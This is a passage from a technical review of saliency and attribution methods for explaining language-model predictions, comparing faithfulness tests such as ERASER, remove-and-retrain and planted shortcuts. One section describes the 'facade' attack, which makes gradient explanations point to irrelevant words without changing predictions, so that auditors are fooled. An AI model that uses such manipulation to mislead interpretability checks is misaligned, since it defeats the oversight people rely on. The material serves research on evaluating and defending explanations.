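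where $p_{\mu \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ in position $\mu$. A language model only predicts forwards, so they use Bayes' rule to work out how well each $v$ fits the words on both sides.

Suppose a prompt contains "flights", and the rest of the prompt makes that word 50% likely in its position, "planes" 30% and "flight" 20%. The model gives its response a probability of 0.6 with "flights", 0.6 with "planes" and 0.1 with "flight". The weighted average is 0.5, so the score for "flights" is $\log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18$. The score is low because "planes", the more likely replacement, makes the response just as probable. If the rest of the prompt made "flights" 99% certain, the score would be almost zero even if the model relied on that word. Redundant words therefore get low scores, as they do with deletion.

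Shilpika and colleagues compared their score with gradient × input, GradientSHAP, deletion scores (also called occlusion), ReAGent and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the results of many random deletions. They report that their score was better than the others or close to them in most cases across four tests of faithfulness. But they used only seven prompts, which is too few to rank six methods, and six models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters.

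The method also requires a very large amount of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt requires scoring 3 million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest considering only the most likely replacements, which would reduce this number, but they have not tested the idea.

### What researchers have tested on large models

Studies have tested AttnLRP on long reasoning from models of about 8 billion parameters, and Integrated Gradients at the sentence level on models of similar size. The evidence in these studies for plain gradient × input and the gradient norm comes from smaller models and short outputs. Liu and colleagues tested both on six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, always explaining a single next word. They zeroed out the highest-scoring 5–20% of tokens and measured how far the target word's log-probability fell. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama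 and English passages, their summary score (higher is better) was 1.12 for gradient × input, 1.16 for the norm, 0.69 for Integrated Gradients and 0.23 for random tokens. Achtibat and colleagues had found gradient × input hardly better than random on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The difference could come from the model or from the test, so neither result reliably predicts how gradient × input would do on a long answer. None of these studies tests SmoothGrad on long answers, although it was Ding and Koehn's best method for Transformers.

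Integrated Gradients also gave poor results when Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, placed an irrelevant story before the passage that answered a question. On all four models, its scores favoured the story over the annotated evidence. However, the researchers explained only the first token of each answer. Their figures are also hard to interpret, because their own method gets between 4.25 and 5.10 on a measure that, as they define it, can't exceed 1 when attribution scores are never negative.

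Some recommendations rest on much less evidence. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, recommends Integrated Gradients to practitioners after inspecting score plots by eye for one small classifier, DistilBERT, on short film-review sentences. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* already uses Integrated Gradients to measure how much each token of a long reasoning trace influences the final answer, in order to train models on the parts that matter.

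Some alternatives to gradients need only forward passes. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) divide a reasoning trace into units and estimate how much each one affects the later ones. The number of forward passes grows in proportion to the number of units. On four reasoning models and five datasets, their scores predicted the effects of altering the text better than the other methods they tried. Such methods require the probabilities of given words but not access to the model's weights. Gradient-based saliency methods do require the weights, so outside researchers can't run them on models whose developers keep the weights private.

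## Do the tests measure faithfulness?

Much of the evidence about saliency comes from removing words and watching the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, gave this approach its two standard measures. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the model's prediction for the input $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

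Suppose a model gives "were" a probability of 0.60 after "The flights the airline was canceling", and an explanation ranks "flights" and "canceling" highest. If removing these two words lowers the probability to 0.05, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.55. If keeping only these two words lowers it to 0.45, sufficiency is the drop of 0.15. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

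Removing random words might lower the probability almost as much, though. If removing two random words lowered it to 0.10 on average, the explanation's choice of words would account for only 0.05 of the 0.55 drop. DeYoung and colleagues therefore included random rankings for comparison. The table shows results for classifiers built on BERT, averaged over removing or keeping between 1% and 50% of the words.

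| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: gradient | LIME | Random | Sufficiency: gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| Fact checking | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

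Words chosen by gradients scored better than random words on comprehensiveness in every case, but clearly better on sufficiency only for film reviews. LIME scored best throughout, but this is less impressive because it learns from random deletions that are very similar to the test.

### Text the model has never seen

The probability may drop only because a text like "Flights canceling" is strange, not because it has lost information. The same problem arises with Hooker and colleagues' damaged images.

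Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the objection is usually stated too weakly. They say that for a single trained model, it is clear that replacing the words changed the prediction. They are concerned about why the model gives the output it does on text unlike its training data.

Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. A word's score is the change in the model's output when BERT's mask token replaces the word. But this training never included a mask, so the output for a mask depends largely on the random starting weights and other settings. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.9 probability of being positive. If its output for a mask is 0.5, "superb" gets a score of 0.4. If another training run produces 0.85 for a mask, the score is 0.05.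 People expect the score to reflect what the model learned about "superb", but much of it depends on how the model happens to treat a mask.

How words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT models and ten models of its close relative RoBERTa on each of two datasets, then removed the same random words in five ways. The models stayed most accurate when mask tokens replaced the missing words or when attention skipped them. On film reviews, BERT lost up to 10 points more accuracy when embeddings were replaced with zeros than when mask tokens were used. Several of the translation studies represented missing words with zeros, so some of the damage they measured may have come from the zeros.

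### Retraining on what is left

One reply is to train new models on the damaged text, so that it is no longer unfamiliar to them. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach, adapting Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test and fixing a weakness in it.

In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model might rely on "great" alone. A faithful explanation would then rank "great" first. But a model retrained with "great" masked can use "liked" and do just as well, so the faithful explanation fails the test. Madsen and colleagues therefore mask 10% of the words, retrain, recompute the scores with the new model, mask another 10%, and so on. If the retrained model relies on "liked", the new scores should show it.

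They compared the resulting accuracy curve with the curve for random masking. A score of 0% means no better than random masking, and 100% means that the first step removed everything useful. They used LSTMs with attention and RoBERTa on eight datasets, four of which appear here. For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, they ranked words by absolute value.

| Model and method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Inference between sentences | Three-fact puzzles |
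|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | 15.7 | 29.8 | 36.5 | 77.7 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 7.6 | 3.1 | 18.7 | 73.0 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 28.0 | 28.4 | −10.7 | 53.9 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 37.8 | 32.5 | −13.9 | 25.9 |
| RoBERTa, gradient norm | 26.1 | 25.4 | 50.7 | 34.0 |
| RoBERTa, gradient × input | 18.6 | 16.9 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients | 32.9 | 35.1 | 56.7 | −27.9 |

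No method scored best in every case. Integrated Gradients, which needs about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient, scored highest on RoBERTa for three of these four datasets but worse than random on the fourth. On RoBERTa, the gradient norm scored higher than gradient × input for all eight datasets, although the uncertainty is large for some of them.

Retraining can leak the correct label through the words that remain. The explanations are for the correct label, so the test removes "bad" from negative reviews, where it supports the label, but tends to leave it in positive ones. The new model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues think such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

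Retraining also means that every step tests a different network, as it does with images. Like the proxy and student models in translation, the retrained models can show that a method tends to work for some kind of model on some task, but not that its explanations of one particular network are faithful.

### Planting the answer

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided removal altogether by building models whose important words they already knew:

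1. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in a dataset, and a rule by which these tokens decide the label.
2. They inserted the tokens into copies of real examples, labelled the copies by the rule, and added them to the training data, which grew by 20%.
3. They checked that the trained model followed the rule. It got at least 99.7% of the test examples with planted tokens right, while a model that had never seen the rule got 50%.
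4. They counted how many of the highest-scoring words were planted tokens.

In the simplest rule, one token decides the label. In another, that token decides the label only if a second token is also present. In the last, the order of two tokens decides the label. For short film reviews, the table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top.

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: with context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: with context | LSTM: ordered pair |
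|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Average of gradient entries | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, from mask or unknown token | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

On BERT, the gradient norm was almost perfect and gradient × input was poor. On LSTMs, gradient × input did much better, while the gradient norm usually found only one token of a pair. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy.

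The second row uses the same gradients as the first but averages their entries, so positive and negative ones cancel. This lowers the score on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4. The drop also casts doubt on some published reports that gradients fail. Hase and colleagues, for example, found that plain gradients did much worse than other methods, but they had summed the entries without removing their signs.

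Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gave exactly the same results on BERT as gradient × input, whether it used 100 steps or 1,000. Layer normalisation is a likely cause. BERT normalises each embedding at the start, so shrinking it towards zero changes almost nothing until it is nearly zero, and nearly every step yields the same ranking.

A planted rule gives a known right answer without relying on human opinion or strange text, which no removal test can do. Madsen, Meade and colleagues object that a model may behave quite differently on examples with a planted token than on ordinary ones. An invented token that determines the label by itself is also about as easy a target as one could design, and because it always supports the prediction, the norm's lack of a sign doesn't hurt its score. The experiment covers only two-way classification. In the agreement tests described earlier, the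 norm did well on BERT base but was close to random on Llama, so its success here may not extend to models that predict the next word.

### Models that know what a blank means

A third reply is to train the model to cope with missing words, and then run the ordinary deletion test on it. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with most of its words removed. Across six datasets, the models lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy on intact text, but were up to 22.9 points more accurate when words were missing. After this training, the method used to remove words made little difference.

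The deletion scores changed as well. For comparison, Hase and colleagues tried many random selections of words for each input and kept the one that scored best. On yes/no questions about a passage, the comprehensiveness of these selections was 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for the specially trained ones. An explanation of an ordinary model can therefore score well partly because the gaps left by the deleted words happen to disrupt the model.

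In the main comparison, Integrated Gradients did worse than this crude search on both measures and all five datasets, even for the specially trained models. The search had an advantage because it optimised the test score directly. Hase and colleagues also explained probabilities instead of logits, and that choice lowered Integrated Gradients' scores on BERT in the planted-token experiment.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on batches in which half the inputs were intact and the other half had anywhere from none to all of their words masked. Accuracy did not suffer across 16 datasets. A statistical test on the model's internal values found that masked inputs were in-distribution for the fine-tuned model in nearly all cases. They then masked words from the highest score down, recomputing the scores as they went. The table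 shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was, on average, than under random masking.

| Method | Short film reviews | Two-fact puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, with sign | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Gradient × input, absolute value | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, with sign | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute value | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Deletion, with sign | 51.6 | 40.2 |

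Deletion scores did very well, partly because they are computed with the same masking that the test uses. The translation results raised the suspicion that wrong signs explain much of the weakness of gradient × input. Consistent with this, dropping the sign closed about two thirds of its gap to the norm on film reviews and most of it on the puzzles. The same change made Integrated Gradients much worse, so its signs must have carried information.

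This is probably the cleanest form of the deletion test, since it examines the model people would use, on inputs that model has learned to handle. But it works only for models with this training, which chatbots trained to predict the next word lack. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar expect the training to be harder to add to such models. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs instead trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked text from the beginning, which takes more computation than adding the training later. Its average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

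### Comparing methods on the same amount of text

For existing language models, researchers have tried to improve the test instead of the model. One approach damages the input less abruptly. It treats each word's score $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word, and replaces the embeddings of the others with zeros. The older measures Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are

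$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

Each $\Delta$ is the distance between the model's original next-word probabilities and its probabilities after blanking everything ($\Delta_0$), or after keeping or removing words according to their scores. Higher values are better for both metrics.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can do well on these measures simply by assigning high scores. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients got 0.089. Random scores did better because they left more of the review in place, 80 words on average compared with 18 for Integrated Gradients.

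Their versions, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Take two explanations of a three-word text, with scores (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.81, 0.09, 0.09). The first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second about 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the second turns into the first, so the two now get the same result, as they should if they differ only in scale. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. These are averages over five datasets, including two in which the model writes free text:

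| Method | Llama: π-Soft-NS | Llama: π-Soft-NC | Mistral: π-Soft-NS | Mistral: π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |

The three gradient methods performed nearly the same. They beat random scores on sufficiency, but on comprehensiveness they did so only for Llama. Most methods also beat random scores only when more than about half of the text remained, which is discouraging for explaining predictions with only a few words.

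Equalising the amount of text doesn't make the text more natural, because the missing words still become zero vectors, one of the more damaging choices in Hase and colleagues' comparison. The method also needs scores between 0 and 1, so it can't treat a negative score as evidence against the prediction.

### Beating random words, whatever replaces the rest

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares the words an explanation selects with random selections. It keeps the 20% of words that the explanation ranks highest and calculates how much of the prediction survives. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left and 0.50 with no text, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. If they preserve more than 46 of 50 random selections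 of the same size do, the explanation has a win rate of 92%.

A second version of the test replaces the other words with words from other examples instead of deleting them. The same two words now preserve 39% of the signal and have a win rate of 68%.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English datasets. With deletion, 18 of the 56 win rates were below 50%, or worse than random, and 14 of those 18 were for gradients. Chance could explain the rates closest to 50%, but not others, such as the 29.5% for GPT-2's gradients on inference between sentences. Where gradients did badly, they often gave their highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence.

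The method of removing words could determine whether attention or the gradient looked better. For a small Llama 3.2 model on the inference task, attention's win rate was 86.4% when words were deleted and 42.6% when they were replaced, while the gradient's stayed at about 83%. Switching between deletion and replacement moved five of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. The median difference on short texts was only 1.7 points. Rewording the prompt also had large effects. For GPT-2 on the inference task, the gradient's win rate was 14.7% with one prompt and 68.6% with another.

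They also applied their test to the steps of written reasoning. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama on commonsense questions, raw comprehensiveness was high, at 0.95, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 19% of the time, because removing almost any step ruined the answer.

Replacement is also flawed, because the borrowed words can introduce evidence for another label. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation. A method that scores best on both meets a stricter standard than any single deletion score sets, but both versions still give the model scrambled text.

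### Attention or saliency?

The same doubts apply to the case against attention. Jain and Wallace treated the poor correlation between attention weights and both gradients and deletion scores as evidence against attention. This argument is circular unless gradients and deletion scores are themselves faithful. If the measures disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this limitation.

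Madsen, Meade and colleagues ran their retraining test on the same LSTM design and datasets that Jain and Wallace used, so the two results can be compared. In the retraining test, attention scored higher than the gradient norm on all eight datasets and higher than gradient × input on six. On these models, the gradients that Jain and Wallace used to judge attention seem to have been no more reliable than attention itself.

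Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly challenged Jain and Wallace's other argument, that very different attention weights can give the same prediction. Jain and Wallace had "detach[ed]" the weights from the parameters that compute them, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to keep the predictions and change the attention. According to Madsen, Meade and colleagues, Wiegreffe and Pinter could not change the attention much without hurting performance, but Pruthi and colleagues later reported doing so. Neither result settles whether an ordinary model's attention is faithful, because training a model to have misleading attention makes it different from an ordinary one.

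In *The Elephant in the Interpretability Room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) questioned why people were debating attention when, as *Order in the Court* (2021) summarizes their point, saliency methods already exist. People who look at attention weights usually want to know which input words mattered. Attention weights describe only one step in the middle of the network, while saliency methods trace the whole computation from the output back to the input words.

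This is a good argument that saliency addresses the right question, but experimental results are mixed on whether it gives better answers than attention. In DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness for all seven datasets, but attention beat gradients on sufficiency for five. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, removed words from the inputs of BERT-like classifiers until the decision changed. On news topics, this required removing 43% of the words when they were selected by attention, 64% by gradient × input, 63% by Integrated Gradients and 67% at random. Attention needed fewer deletions than both gradient methods on four of five datasets. However, they did not test the gradient norm, which did far better than gradient × input on BERT in the planted-token experiment. Saliency methods therefore vary too much to be judged against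 attention as a group.

### Changing the gradients but not the predictions

Someone can also deliberately make a model's gradients misleading. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a trained text model with a second network, called a facade, that has very large gradients on irrelevant words such as "the" and "of". In sentiment analysis, natural language inference and question answering, the merged model made almost the same predictions as the original, but its saliency maps were very different.

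A small formula shows how this is possible. Suppose an input has two words, each represented by a single number, and someone adds

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 0.001\,\sin\big(10{,}000\,(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

to the model's output. The output never changes by more than 0.001. But at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the gradient changes by 10 for the first word and −10 for the second, and so does gradient × input. Integrated Gradients doesn't help. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays on the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the gradient of $g$ is the same everywhere, so its scores also change by 10 and −10. They still add up to the right total, because the two changes cancel. Deletion scores change by at most 0.002.

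SmoothGrad would be less vulnerable to this trick because noise moves its copies of the input off the line, and the wave averages out. But Wang and colleagues' facade made SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients all produce misleading explanations.

Their attack requires control over the model's weights, so it is a serious problem for an auditor explaining a model whose supplier has something to hide, and a smaller one for developers explaining their own. It covers the main gradient methods on text, but Wang and colleagues did not test the repaired backward passes for Transformers or show that ordinary training produces anything like a facade. The large improvement from SmoothGrad in word alignment suggests that ordinary training does leave some unintended rapid variation in the gradient.

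Jacovi and Goldberg's first assumption is that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. If that is true, the experiment proves these methods unfaithful. But one can also reject the assumption, since the merged model contains an extra network. The merged model's gradients accurately measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. The mistake is to treat that response as a measure of importance.

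### What the scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves the theorem mentioned earlier about methods with both conservation and linearity. The theorem does not assume an attacker, and it applies to both Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on averaging a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

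Consider two models with one input, both at $x = 2$ and with a baseline of 0:

- The first computes $x/2$, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- The second rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 1 at $x = 2$.

Integrated Gradients gives $x$ a score of 1 in both cases, because conservation requires it. But a small increase in $x$ would raise the first output and lower the second, so the score can't be used to predict the direction of the change.

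The theorem extends this to many inputs. If the models under consideration are flexible enough, as neural networks easily are, then in the worst case, using the scores to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near an input is no better than guessing at random. The scores could still do better than chance on a typical trained model, where the output may curve much less.

Plain gradients and the gradient norm fall outside the theorem because their scores don't have to add up to a particular total. In the example, the gradients are 0.5 and −1, which correctly predict the effect of a small increase. Gradient × input generally falls outside the theorem too. Whether LRP does depends on the version, since many versions lose some relevance to biases and AttnLRP gives up exact conservation by design.

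Which method is suitable depends on the question being asked. In both models, setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output by exactly 1. Integrated Gradients gives this effect of deletion correctly but is uninformative about small changes, which the gradient measures correctly without showing the effect of deletion. When several words interact, Integrated Gradients is no longer guaranteed to be right about deletion. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know about the model, then running it repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer that question directly.
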